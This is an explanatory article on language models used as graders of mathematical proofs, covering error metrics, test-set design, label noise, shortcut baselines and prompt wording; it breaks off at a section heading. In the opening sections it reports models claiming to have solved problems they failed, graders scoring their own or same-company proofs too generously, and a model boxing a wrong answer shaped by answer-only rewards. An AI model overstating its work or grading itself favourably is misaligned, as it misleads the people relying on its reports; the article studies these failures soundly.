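# Using language models to grade mathematical proofs: prompt wording, reinforcement learning and the question of style versus validity

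## What a proof grader does and how its mistakes are counted

A proof grader is a large language model that reads a mathematical proof written in ordinary language and judges whether the argument holds. Research papers also call it a verifier, a judge or an "LLM-as-a-judge". The model that wrote the proof is called the proof writer, and the same model can do both jobs. A proof is valid if its argument establishes the statement, however well or badly it is written. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) found that further training raised a grader's scores on proofs without making it more precise on problems with a known answer. They inferred that current models often reward style or procedure over validity.

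The need for graders became clear in early 2025. Language models were doing well on contests such as the AIME, an American school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether this skill carried over to proofs. They gave models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), starting within hours of the problems' release. Four experts with national olympiad experience marked the solutions, with two experts on each problem and a maximum of 7 points per problem. Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%. The best, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but these models almost always claimed to have solved it.

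The same team then used models as graders, also with poor results. They gave each grader the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a marked answer. OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 still gave points for unjustified steps. On average, o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points, compared with 0.9 from the experts. OpenAI's o4-mini gave marks much closer to the experts' but favoured solutions from OpenAI models.

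In July 2026, dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese company RedNote, earned a perfect score of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. But in *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), who run the evaluation platform MathArena, still call verifying model-written proofs one of the main bottlenecks in using language models for research mathematics.

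### Why matching works for answers and not for proofs

A problem with a single final answer is easy to check. A program extracts the number or formula from the solution and compares it with the known answer, either as text or by testing whether the two are mathematically equal. MathArena used a symbolic parser for this until August 2026, then switched to a language model because harder problems had made the parser brittle. Dekoninck and colleagues found that the new checker agreed with the true label on 99.65% of past responses. The new checker still only compares answers and does not need to follow the argument in the solution.

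*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why proofs are hard to grade by comparing final answers. Many proof problems have no final answer, and where one exists, a correct answer does not show that the reasoning was sound.

Suppose the problem is to find the sum of the first 100 odd numbers. A solution observes that 1 = 1², 1 + 3 = 2² and 1 + 3 + 5 = 3², and concludes that the sum is 100², or 10,000. A program that checks only the final answer would give this full credit, but the reasoning is invalid because three cases don't prove that the pattern continues to the hundredth. Extending a pattern this way can give a wrong answer. If points on a circle are all joined by straight lines, the maximum number of regions is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points, but 31 rather than 32 for six. A valid proof of the original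 sum would note that the *k*th odd number equals *k*² − (*k* − 1)², so when the terms are added, everything cancels except 100².

Petrov and colleagues often saw this jump from small cases to a general claim. They also saw the model QwQ correctly deduce that the solution to a problem was "all even numbers", then box the single number 2 as its final answer, apparently because training on answers alone had rewarded boxed answers.

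A program can check each step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but only if a person or a model can produce the formal version. Dekoninck and colleagues tested models on the September 2026 edition of ArXivLean, MathArena's set of recent research results stated in Lean. The best general-purpose model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, proved 47.2% of the statements, after the team had screened out results that looked too hard to formalise. Most mathematics, in classrooms and in journals, is written in ordinary language anyway.

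### What goes in and what comes out

The grader always receives the problem and the proof. It may also receive a reference solution (a known correct proof) and a marking scheme (a list of what earns or loses points on that problem). *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls the version with both "Full" and the version with neither "Blind".

A marking scheme, also commonly called a rubric, ties points to specific steps in a proof. Ma and colleagues print one for a USAMO 2025 problem that asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. It gives 1 point for reducing the problem to its smallest case, 2 for a counting argument showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position, 2 for deducing that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row, and 2 for proving the lemma that completes the proof.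 A solution with a flawed lemma can earn at most 5 points. A solution that only works through specific examples earns none, and under the same rule the odd-number argument above would also earn none.

The grader outputs either a verdict, correct or incorrect, or a score from 0 to 7, the scale used in the major olympiads. It usually gives reasons too, such as where the first serious error lies and whether that error is fatal or a slip that one line would fix. Choosing a cut-off turns a score into a verdict. Mahdavi and colleagues counted 6 or 7 as correct and anything lower as incorrect. Moving the cut-off changes how strict the grader appears without changing how it assesses proofs.

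### Uses, and training by reward

Researchers use graders to score models. MathArena, for example, marked the USAMO 2026 with a jury of language models, and people then reviewed every solution. Researchers also use graders to choose among candidate proofs. A proof writer can produce dozens of attempts at one problem, and a grader that picks out a sound one makes the whole system better at mathematics without further training. Finally, researchers use graders to provide the reward when training a model.

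That last use builds on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind much of the progress on final-answer problems. In its basic form it goes like this:

1. The model receives a problem and writes a solution.
2. A program checks the final answer against the known one.
3. The solution earns a reward of 1 if the answers match and 0 if they do not.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights so that solutions like the rewarded ones become more probable.
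5. The cycle repeats over thousands of problems.

Step 4 is difficult because a reward of 1 means much less on an easy problem, where nearly every attempt succeeds, than on a hard one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) addresses this by sampling several outputs for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes outputs with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable.

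Suppose a grader in training judges one invalid proof sixteen times, rejecting it four times (reward 1) and accepting it twelve times (reward 0). The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each judgement's weight is the difference between its reward and the average, divided by the standard deviation, which gives about +1.73 for a rejection and −0.58 for an acceptance. The update therefore reinforces each rejection more strongly than it discourages each acceptance. If all sixteen judgements had agreed, every difference would be zero and the proof would contribute nothing to the update.

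Mahdavi and colleagues trained a grader on this pattern, starting from Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 and drawing sixteen samples per prompt. The reward depended only on whether the verdict matched a human label, so a grader that rejected a flawed proof for a mistaken reason received the same reward as one that found the actual error.

Training a grader is easy to confuse with training a proof writer because both can use the same algorithm. A grader in training is given a problem and a proof, outputs a judgement, and is rewarded based on human labels. A proof writer in training is given only the problem, outputs a proof, and is rewarded based on the grader's judgement. If the grader makes a wrong judgement during its own training, it misses a reward. If it accepts an invalid proof while the proof writer is being trained, that proof earns the same reward as a valid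 one, and the writer learns to produce more like it.

### Counting mistakes

A grader can make two kinds of mistake. It can judge an invalid proof correct, which is a false acceptance, or judge a valid proof incorrect, which is a false rejection. How much each matters depends on what the grades are used for. Someone picking one good proof out of a hundred can tolerate a few false rejections, but a teacher marking an exam can't.

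Five summary measures recur in this literature. A hypothetical grader illustrates how they behave. It accepts 80% of valid proofs, rejects 75% of invalid ones, and grades two piles of 2,000 proofs each. The share of valid proofs, called the base rate, is 50% in one pile and 5% in the other. The lower rate might occur with hard problems that the proof writer seldom solves.

| Measure | Definition | Half valid | 5% valid |
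|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (true positive rate) | Share of valid proofs that the grader accepts | 80% | 80% |
| True negative rate | Share of invalid proofs that the grader rejects | 75% | 75% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and true negative rate | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Precision | Share of accepted proofs that are valid | 76% | 14% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 78% | 24% |

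In the half-valid pile, the grader accepts 800 of the 1,000 valid proofs and 250 of the 1,000 invalid ones, so its precision is 800 out of 1,050, or 76%. In the other pile, it accepts 80 of the 100 valid proofs and 475 of the 1,900 invalid ones, so its precision is 80 out of 555, or 14%. The grader's acceptance rates for valid and invalid proofs are the same in both piles, but in the second pile about six of every seven proofs it accepts are invalid. To reach 90% precision there with the same recall, it would have to accept no more than about one in 214 invalid proofs, instead of one in four.

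Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, gives little warning of this problem and can mislead. It is nearly the same for the two piles (77.5% and 75.25%), and a grader that rejected every proof would score 95% on the second. In a real case, Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5, a strong model in 2025, to judge 48 invalid attempts at two hard USAMO 2025 problems. It accepted seven, so its accuracy was 85% and its precision was zero.

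The numbers in the worked example are also not far from those of much newer models. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level that experts had labelled. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum. It stays close to the smaller of the two, so a grader cannot get a high F1 by doing well on only one. Kong and colleagues report a "Balanced F1", which is the harmonic mean of recall and true negative rate. Unlike ordinary F1, it does not depend on the base rate, so the two scores should not be compared.

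Faults in the test set also affect all of these measures. In practice, a proof counts as "valid" if a human marker labelled it correct, and a grader that judges proofs superficially can score well if the test set is unbalanced.

Papers also differ in what they call a "positive". In *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025), which studies graders that look hard for errors, a false positive is a proof whose errors the grader missed. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), a positive is a detected error, so a false positive is a good proof that the model called wrong. That paper gives DeepSeek-V3 a false-positive rate of 100%, which means the model rejected all 247 good proofs. A reader used to the opposite convention would conclude that it accepted every bad one. The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection"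 avoid this confusion.

### Strictness and discrimination

A grader's strictness is how readily it rejects proofs, and its discrimination is how well it separates valid proofs from invalid ones at any given strictness. It is easy to make a grader stricter by raising the cut-off from 6 points to 7 or adding a stern sentence to the prompt, but it will then reject more valid proofs as well as more invalid ones. Improving discrimination is harder because the grader has to detect differences between proofs that it used to miss.

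The two graders below are invented, and each runs at a lenient and a strict setting.

| Grader and setting | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Precision, half valid | Precision, 5% valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, lenient | 90% | 59% | 69% | 10% |
| A, strict | 60% | 90% | 86% | 24% |
| B, lenient | 90% | 85% | 86% | 24% |
| B, strict | 60% | 98% | 97% | 61% |

Grader B discriminates better than grader A because, at the same recall, it always rejects more of the invalid proofs. But strict A and lenient B have the same precision at any base rate, even though strict A rejects 40% of the valid proofs and lenient B only 10%. A rise in precision after a new prompt or a round of training is therefore ambiguous unless the change in recall is also known.

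In tests by Kong and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of valid proofs and rejected only 37.9% of invalid ones, so it was far more lenient than GPT-5.5. It is less clear whether it was also worse at telling valid proofs from invalid ones. Its balanced accuracy was lower, at 67% against 76%. But the two graders are nearly tied under a standard model from signal detection theory, which treats a grader's confidence in valid and in invalid proofs as two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The curves are about 1.5 standard deviations apart for Opus 4.8 and 1.4 for GPT-5.5. One pair of rates per grader is not enough to determine which discriminates better, but running each at several levels of strictness could be. Gains from training are ambiguous in the same way, and Mahdavi and colleagues suspected that their own trained grader had improved more in calibration than in mathematics.

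## Building a test set that exposes a shallow grader

A test of proof graders needs labels that are reliable and that a grader can't guess from how a proof looks. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), a public collection, falls short on both counts. It contains 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems, mostly from school olympiads. Six models from early 2025 wrote the proofs: o4-mini, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Mini, Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-R1. Thirteen judges, who had all competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of their country's selection, marked about 43% of the proofs correct and the rest incorrect.

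### How much noise the labels carry

Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of them. The corpus's own results table lists this figure as human accuracy, and Mahdavi and colleagues repeat it, but it is a rate of agreement. Two judges agree when both are right and also when both are wrong. If each judge errs with probability *p*, independently of the other, then

(1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904,

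which gives *p* ≈ 5%. A single judge would then be right about 95% of the time. The independence assumption is generous, though. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error in the proof, and a well-hidden error is likely to get past both. They would then agree on a wrong label, and the true error rate would be above 5%.

Wrong labels limit what the test can measure. If 5% of them are wrong, a perfect grader scores about 95%. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, taking the majority of eight verdicts, scored 87.67% on the 292 test proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues compared this with 90.4% and concluded that the set was unsuitable for evaluating strong graders. The gap to 95% is wider, about seven points or 21 proofs, but their conclusion still holds because the set is small. With 292 proofs, a score near 88% has a 95% margin of error of almost four points either way. GPT-5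 scored 90.8%, Grok 4 89.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.1%, each by majority of five verdicts. These scores are all within one another's margins of error. The set can separate these models from a weak grader such as GPT-4.1, which scored 61%, but it can barely rank them.

After the judges had graded several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues began showing them a summary by o4-mini that listed possible errors without giving a verdict. The judges reported working faster and catching more errors, and the rate at which o4-mini's own verdicts matched theirs did not change significantly. Even so, a judge is more likely to notice an error that the summary lists than one it omits, so the labels may favour graders that miss the same errors as o4-mini.

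### Predicting the label without reading the argument

Mahdavi and colleagues then showed that simple programs could predict many of the labels without following any mathematics. In the first experiment, they used a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to turn each problem and proof into embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a text's topic and wording. They trained a two-layer neural network to predict the label from these embeddings. It scored 75.3%, nearly five points above Claude Sonnet 4.

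The second experiment needed no training at all, only a rule:

1. If the problem contains the word "triangle", answer "incorrect".
2. Otherwise, if the separator "---" appears, answer "correct".
3. Otherwise, answer "incorrect".

The rule scored 65.1%, ahead of Qwen3-8B (64.4%) and GPT-4.1 (61.4%). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only about 36% of the test proofs are labeled "correct", so rejecting every proof would score about 64%. The rule beat that baseline by roughly three proofs, and GPT-4.1 fell below it. The embedding classifier is stronger evidence, since it beat the baseline by about 11 points.

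Both shortcuts work because the set is imbalanced. The word "triangle" predicts an invalid proof because models often get geometry wrong. The corpus's judges saw them confuse the orientation of angles, pick out the wrong equal angles and reverse the order of points. The separator predicts a valid proof less directly, because it indicates which model wrote the proof. OpenAI's reasoning models habitually put three hyphens between the sections of a proof, and they also wrote more correct proofs than the other models.

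Suppose a test set has 100 proofs from each of two writers, and 70 of the first writer's proofs are valid but only 20 of the second's. A grader that accepts everything by the first writer and rejects everything by the second grades 150 of the 200 proofs correctly, or 75%, without checking any steps.

Problem difficulty is another clue of this kind in the corpus. The best model on each competition solved 92% of the Irish olympiad problems but only 18% of those from the IMO Shortlist, the pool from which the IMO's problems come. A grader that can tell how hard a problem is can therefore guess well whether a proof is correct.

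Training on similar proofs can teach a grader these clues along with any mathematics. Dekoninck and colleagues trained a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, on part of the corpus. Its score on the test proofs, using the majority of five verdicts, rose from 71.3% to 88.1%, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on 560 solutions to problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest, the trained model scored 77.0% and the untrained one 72.4%, a gain of less than five points instead of 17. Harder mathematics may explain some of this, since Gemini 2.5 Pro also dropped to 76.7%, but o4-mini stayed at 85%. Testing only on proofs from the same source as the training proofs would have missed the smaller gain.

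### Problems with known answers

Mahdavi and colleagues added a test, Challenge-19, that doesn't depend on human labels. It has 19 hard problems with whole-number answers from American contests: 12 from the Harvard-MIT tournaments, four from Carnegie Mellon's CMIMC and three from the AIME. A problem qualified if GPT-OSS-120B solved it at least once but less than 70% of the time. That model and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 then wrote full solutions, and for each problem the team selected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers.

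Because of this balance, a grader that rejects every geometry solution, or accepts everything from one writer, does no better than chance. The main measure is precision, which here means the share of accepted solutions that have the right answer. A grader that accepts solutions at random has a precision of 50%.

A wrong answer proves that a solution is invalid, so accepting it is certainly a mistake, but a right answer may still rest on a faulty argument, as with the sum of odd numbers. Suppose a grader accepts 100 solutions, of which 60 have the right answer. Its precision on Challenge-19 is 60%. If 12 of those 60 use a faulty argument, only 48 of the accepted solutions are valid. Precision on this test is therefore an upper limit on precision as the rest of the literature uses the term. Recall is harder to interpret, because it falls when a grader correctly rejects a right answer reached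 by a faulty argument.

The gap between right answers and valid proofs depends on which model wrote the proof. On the final-answer problems in the Open Proof Corpus, requiring a valid proof as well as the right answer cut o3's score by almost 30% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only 8%.

A grader that can solve a problem may also achieve high precision on Challenge-19 by comparing its own answer with the one in front of it, without reading the proof. Newer graders can do this more often, because the problems' difficulty was set using GPT-OSS-120B, a model from 2025. High precision is therefore only weak evidence that a grader isn't shallow, though low precision is good evidence that it is. Nineteen problems is also a small sample, even with many solutions to each, because solutions to the same problem tend to repeat the same mistakes.

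For this reason Mahdavi and colleagues used Challenge-19 alongside sets of human-marked proofs. One of these, VerProofArena, has 204 proofs from the 2025 editions of the USAMO, the IMO and the IMC, a contest for university students. Most of its labels come from at least two markers or from official acceptance, which makes them the most reliable of the team's sets. But at most about one proof in six can be valid, since a lenient grader that accepted nearly all the valid ones had a precision of only 17%. Google's Gemini wrote most of the valid proofs, so a grader could again guess the label by recognising the writer.

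VerProofBench, the other main set, has 429 proofs that experts scored from 0 to 7 for Ma and colleagues' work on fine-grained grading. GPT-OSS-120B judged 89.1% of them correctly, with a precision of 73.6% and a recall of 78.5%. These figures imply that about 22% of the proofs are valid, so a grader that rejected every proof would be about 78% accurate.

Mahdavi and colleagues also removed proofs longer than 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) from all their sets. All of those proofs were invalid, so a grader could have identified them by length alone.

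### Planting errors on purpose

All the sets so far contain errors that models made and people had to find. For Trojan-Bench, Ospanov and colleagues instead added errors to correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO. They matched the parts of each solution to the marking scheme, picked a target grade at random, and chose errors that should reduce the score to that grade. Errors in fundamental steps lost more points because later steps depended on them.

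The test set had 48 solutions, all made by people. The team counted 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors, eight computational slips and six incomplete justifications. Six entries had no error.

Two annotators graded the solutions independently. They gave exactly the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. The team's main summary of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the markers' disagreements with those that would arise by chance:

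κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the two grades for the same proof) ÷ (average squared difference when the grades are paired at random)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The measure squares the size of each disagreement, so a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement.

Suppose one marker gives four proofs 0, 0, 7 and 7, and another gives them 0, 1, 7 and 4. The squared differences are 0, 1, 0 and 9, which average 2.5. Pairing every grade from the first marker with every grade from the second gives an average squared difference of 20. Kappa is 1 − 2.5/20, or 0.875, even though the markers agreed exactly on only two of the four proofs. The annotators of Trojan-Bench reached a kappa of 0.76.

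Planting errors in a reference solution gives researchers more control than collecting proofs does, because they know where each error is and how many marks it should lose. Every version also comes from the same solution, so a grader gains little from recognising a writer's habits.

But planted errors may not resemble the ones that models make. Ospanov and colleagues planted logical gaps most often because these are easier to control and to spot, but models' own errors aren't selected for those qualities. Errors in the Open Proof Corpus can be much stranger. Grok 3 Mini "proved" a geometry statement by checking specific triangles and attributed the remaining discrepancies to rounding. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same geometry problem from the 2004 IMO Shortlist in more than 15 solutions, many of them to problems outside geometry, usually where it seemed to be stuck.

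A planted error is also surrounded by an otherwise good proof, so a grader that has the reference solution might find the error by comparing the two texts. That wouldn't work on a proof that uses a different approach. With only six problems, Trojan-Bench is better suited to finding which kinds of error a grader misses than to predicting how well it will grade proofs from a new model.

To produce more examples, the team built TROJAN, a pipeline around Claude Opus 4.6. The model receives a problem, a reference solution, a marking scheme, a target score for each line of the scheme and one human-made example. It writes a flawed solution, criticises it under a separate prompt and revises it, stopping when the solution passes two critiques in a row or after five rounds. The pipeline produced 200 solutions to problems from four competitions.

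Two experts audited 50 of these solutions. Their grades agreed well with the target grades, with a kappa of 0.78, but about 17% of the targets were off by more than one point. A target grade records what the model was asked to write, and the finished solution may contain more or fewer errors than intended.

The synthetic solutions were also easier to grade. On two sets of 48 solutions to the same six problems, the average kappa of graders including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.07 higher on the synthetic set than on the human-made one. Ospanov and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.6 out of their evaluation because earlier research had found that models favour their own text. The bias can also run the other way. In the Open Proof Corpus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 each graded their own proofs less accurately than those of other models.

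### Checking the reasons as well as the verdict

Kong and colleagues used only errors that models had made, but asked experts for much more than a label. Their test set, VerifierBench, contains 888 proofs for problems from university examinations, textbooks and a Chinese student contest.

To find informative proofs, the team ran an open-weight model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, several times on each candidate and measured the entropy of its verdicts. Entropy is zero when all the verdicts agree and highest when they split evenly. The team discarded proofs that were trivial for the model to judge and kept plausible ones on which its verdicts differed. This makes the test hard, but it may also remove proofs that a good test needs. If the model wrongly accepts an invalid proof every time, its verdicts all agree, so the filter can discard that proof.

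Experts with PhD-level training read each proof as a whole and recorded both fatal errors, which break the argument, and recoverable errors, which need only a local repair. Many earlier benchmarks record only the first error in a proof, and in a model's proof that error is often minor.

One proof in the set is meant to show that, of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which is a recoverable error. By step 9 the proof has shown that a shortest curve, if there is one, must be a circle. It then makes a fatal error by concluding that the circle is the shortest curve without showing that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would lead to the false conclusion that 1 is the largest whole number, because every whole number above 1 has a square larger than itself, which leaves 1 as the only candidate.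 An annotator who stopped at the first error would have recorded the sign error and missed the fatal one.

A grader taking the test must explain its verdict. GPT-OSS-120B then compares the explanation with the expert's notes and awards credit. On an invalid proof with a fatal error, the credit is as follows:

| What the grader did | Credit |
|---|---|
| Found the first fatal error and every recoverable error before it, with no serious false alarms | 1 |
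| Found the first fatal error but missed lesser ones or raised a few minor false alarms | 0.75 |
| Rejected the proof on weak or mistaken grounds | 0.5 |
| Accepted the proof | 0 |

When Kong and colleagues checked this automatic marking against experts, the two agreed 96.7% of the time.

The team tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Checking the models' reasons as well as their verdicts lowered the average true negative rate from 57.5% to 45.2%. That drop, about a fifth of the credit for correct rejections, understates the problem, because a correct rejection for the wrong reason still earns half credit. A test of verdicts alone would count all the correct rejections as successes, but between 43% and 86% of them came with an incomplete or faulty explanation. The share is 43% if all the lost credit came from weak or mistaken grounds,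 and 86% if it all came from lesser faults.

### Where to draw the line for "correct"

Test sets also differ in how good a proof must be to count as correct. The Open Proof Corpus told its judges to pass any proof that would earn at least 5 points out of 7, so a proof could pass with two easily fixed slips. Mahdavi and colleagues required at least 6 on VerProofBench. Kong and colleagues counted a proof as correct only if it had no errors, not even recoverable ones, which is close to requiring all 7 points.

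The effect on a grader's scores can be large. For example, a set of 100 proofs might include 20 that deserve 7 points, ten that deserve 6, five that deserve 5 and 65 that deserve less. Suppose a grader accepts only the 30 proofs that deserve 6 or 7.

| Cut-off | Closest test set | Proofs labelled correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 only | VerifierBench | 20 | 67% | 100% |
| 6 and above | VerProofBench | 30 | 100% | 100% |
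| 5 and above | Open Proof Corpus | 35 | 100% | 86% |

The same verdicts on the same proofs look lenient under the first cut-off, perfect under the second and slightly harsh under the third.

The strictest cut-off also departs from the ordinary meaning of a valid proof. Kong and colleagues note that a recoverable error doesn't necessarily invalidate the whole argument, yet on VerifierBench, accepting a sound proof with one notation slip counts as a false acceptance. Some of the measured leniency may therefore be a reasonable tolerance of small slips. This probably isn't the main explanation, at least for GPT-5.5, since the team traced about two-thirds of that model's false acceptances to reasoning errors such as unjustified leaps and false claims.

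Any cut-off also makes small differences between markers matter more. The Trojan-Bench annotators differed on 42% of the solutions, usually by a single point. These differences hardly affect kappa, but a cut-off of 6 turns scores of 5 and 6 into opposite labels.

### A checklist for a sound test set

- **Measure the label noise.** Have two people mark a good share of the proofs independently, publish their rate of agreement and the error rate it implies, and settle disagreements before fixing the labels. Keep model-written comments away from the markers for at least part of the set.
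- **Balance within problems and writers.** Each problem and each writer should contribute both valid and invalid proofs, in similar numbers. An even split across the whole set is not enough.
- **Run cheap baselines first.** Try rejecting everything, guessing from the writer's identity and training a classifier on embeddings. A grader deserves credit only for what it scores above the best of these.
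- **Test on unfamiliar material.** Include proofs from competitions, subjects and writers that played no part in the grader's training.
- **Add problems with known answers.** Choose ones that the grader can't reliably solve itself, and treat precision on them as an upper limit.
- **Use both natural and planted errors.** Keep any model that planted errors out of the list of graders under test.
- **Record the location of the fatal error.** Without it, nobody can check whether a grader rejected a proof for the right reason.
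- **Keep the original scores.** Choose the cut-off before testing, then report results at the neighbouring cut-offs too.
- **Collect enough proofs and problems.** At 90% accuracy, a margin of one point either way requires about 3,500 independent proofs, and several proofs of one problem are not independent.

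## Wording the judge prompt

The easiest way to change a grader is to rewrite its prompt, which can have a larger effect than switching to a stronger model. Mahdavi and colleagues compared three prompts that other researchers had written for similar tasks. They changed only the output format, standardising it so that a program could read the verdicts.

### Three prompts, three standards of proof

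The General Summary prompt comes from ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the wrong step in a solution. The grader reviews the steps in order, recalculating where necessary. When it finds an error, it must describe it, suggest a correction and "stop further analysis of subsequent steps". If it finds none, it judges the solution correct. The prompt doesn't define an error, so the grader has to decide whether a skipped line of algebra counts as one.

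The OPC prompt, from the Open Proof Corpus, sets the same pass mark as the corpus's human judges used, 5 points out of 7. It tells the grader to deduct about a point for each of three kinds of slip: a small, easily fixed miscalculation, a missed edge case that is easy to settle, and a skipped step that follows easily. Faults that should fail a proof include calling a hard step trivial, leaving out long algebra, generalising from a pattern and citing a theorem that nobody can find. The grader also receives the proof writer's instructions, which forbid skipping steps.

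GIMO is the strictest of the three. A proof is correct "only if every step is rigorously justified". The grader must classify each problem it finds as a critical error or a justification gap. A critical error breaks the chain of reasoning, so the grader checks only the parts of the proof that don't depend on it. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a full argument. The grader notes the gap, assumes the step is true and carries on. The grader must not "correct the errors or fill the gaps".

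This strictness suits GIMO's original purpose. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang wrote the prompt for a system that writes a proof, checks it and revises it. According to *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), the loop ends when the checker can't find any more flaws. A false rejection therefore adds one more round of revision, but a false acceptance ends the process with a flawed proof.

The three prompts can lead to different verdicts on the same proof, even when the grader understands it perfectly. In a textbook proof that √2 is irrational, the writer supposes that √2 = *p*/*q* in lowest terms, deduces that *p*² is even, and writes "so *p* is even" without explaining why. The proof passes under OPC because this step follows without much work, but it fails under a literal reading of GIMO because the missing explanation is a justification gap. The verdict under General Summary depends on what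 the grader considers an error.

### The same prompts on three graders

Mahdavi and colleagues tested the prompts on three open-weight models from 2025: Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 (Qwen3-30B below), GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.5-Air. None had extra training as a grader. Each verdict is a majority vote of five, and the percentages are averages over 32 runs. "Arena" stands for VerProofArena and "Bench" for VerProofBench.

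| Grader | Prompt | Arena precision | Arena recall | Arena F1 | Bench precision | Bench recall | Bench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | General Summary | 18.3 | 99.9 | 30.9 | 33.4 | 86.6 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | OPC | 22.9 | 100.0 | 37.2 | 39.2 | 91.1 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | GIMO | 57.6 | 87.1 | 69.3 | 75.8 | 55.8 | 64.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | General Summary | 41.8 | 95.5 | 58.2 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 67.4 |
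| GPT-OSS-120B | OPC | 46.3 | 99.2 | 63.1 | 73.6 | 78.5 | 76.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GIMO | 94.1 | 45.1 | 60.9 | 95.0 | 26.2 | 41.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | General Summary | 20.5 | 94.5 | 33.7 | 37.9 | 82.0 | 51.8 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | OPC | 20.9 | 95.9 | 34.3 | 42.5 | 88.9 | 57.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | GIMO | 54.6 | 83.9 | 66.1 | 72.9 | 60.9 | 66.3 |

On VerProofArena, replacing the OPC prompt with the GIMO prompt raised Qwen3-30B's precision from 22.9% to 57.6% and lowered its recall by 13 points. Keeping the OPC prompt and replacing Qwen3-30B with GPT-OSS-120B, a much stronger grader, raised precision only to 46.3%. The GIMO prompt had a similar effect on GLM-4.5-Air as on Qwen3-30B.

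GPT-OSS-120B did not. Under GIMO, almost all the proofs it accepted were valid, but the share of valid proofs it accepted fell to 45% on VerProofArena and 26% on VerProofBench. This is probably because GPT-OSS-120B was already fairly strict, which is supported by the share of invalid proofs each grader accepted. Mahdavi and colleagues don't list that share, but it can be calculated from their figures for VerProofBench, where about 94 of the 429 proofs are valid. With OPC, for example, Qwen3-30B accepted about 86 valid proofs at a precision of 39.2%, so it must have accepted about 133 of the 335 invalid ones, or 40%.

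| Invalid proofs accepted on VerProofBench | General Summary | OPC | GIMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 48% | 40% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 38% | 34% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 8% | 0.4% |

The first two graders were very lenient, so a stern prompt could correct a lot. GPT-OSS-120B already rejected more than 90% of the invalid proofs, so the additional proofs it rejected under a stern prompt were mostly valid.

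Even for Qwen3-30B, whether GIMO is the better prompt depends on the share of proofs that are valid. GIMO's F1 is higher partly because most of the proofs in both sets are invalid. If half the proofs in VerProofBench were valid and the grader's acceptance rates stayed the same, Qwen3-30B's F1 would be 79% with OPC and 69% with GIMO. The order would also reverse for GLM-4.5-Air.

On VerProofBench, every grader accepted more of the valid proofs and fewer of the invalid ones with OPC than with General Summary, so the graders were better at telling valid proofs from invalid ones with OPC. OPC's list of typical faults may have helped them find errors.

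The OPC and GIMO prompts differ mostly in strictness. The bell-curve model used earlier to compare GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 gives similar separations for both prompts. For both Qwen3-30B and GLM-4.5-Air, the separation is 1.6 standard deviations with OPC and 1.8 with GIMO. For GPT-OSS-120B, it is 2.2 with OPC and 2.0 with GIMO, but the GIMO figure is rough because the model accepted only one or two invalid proofs under that prompt.

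### A strict prompt and problems with known answers

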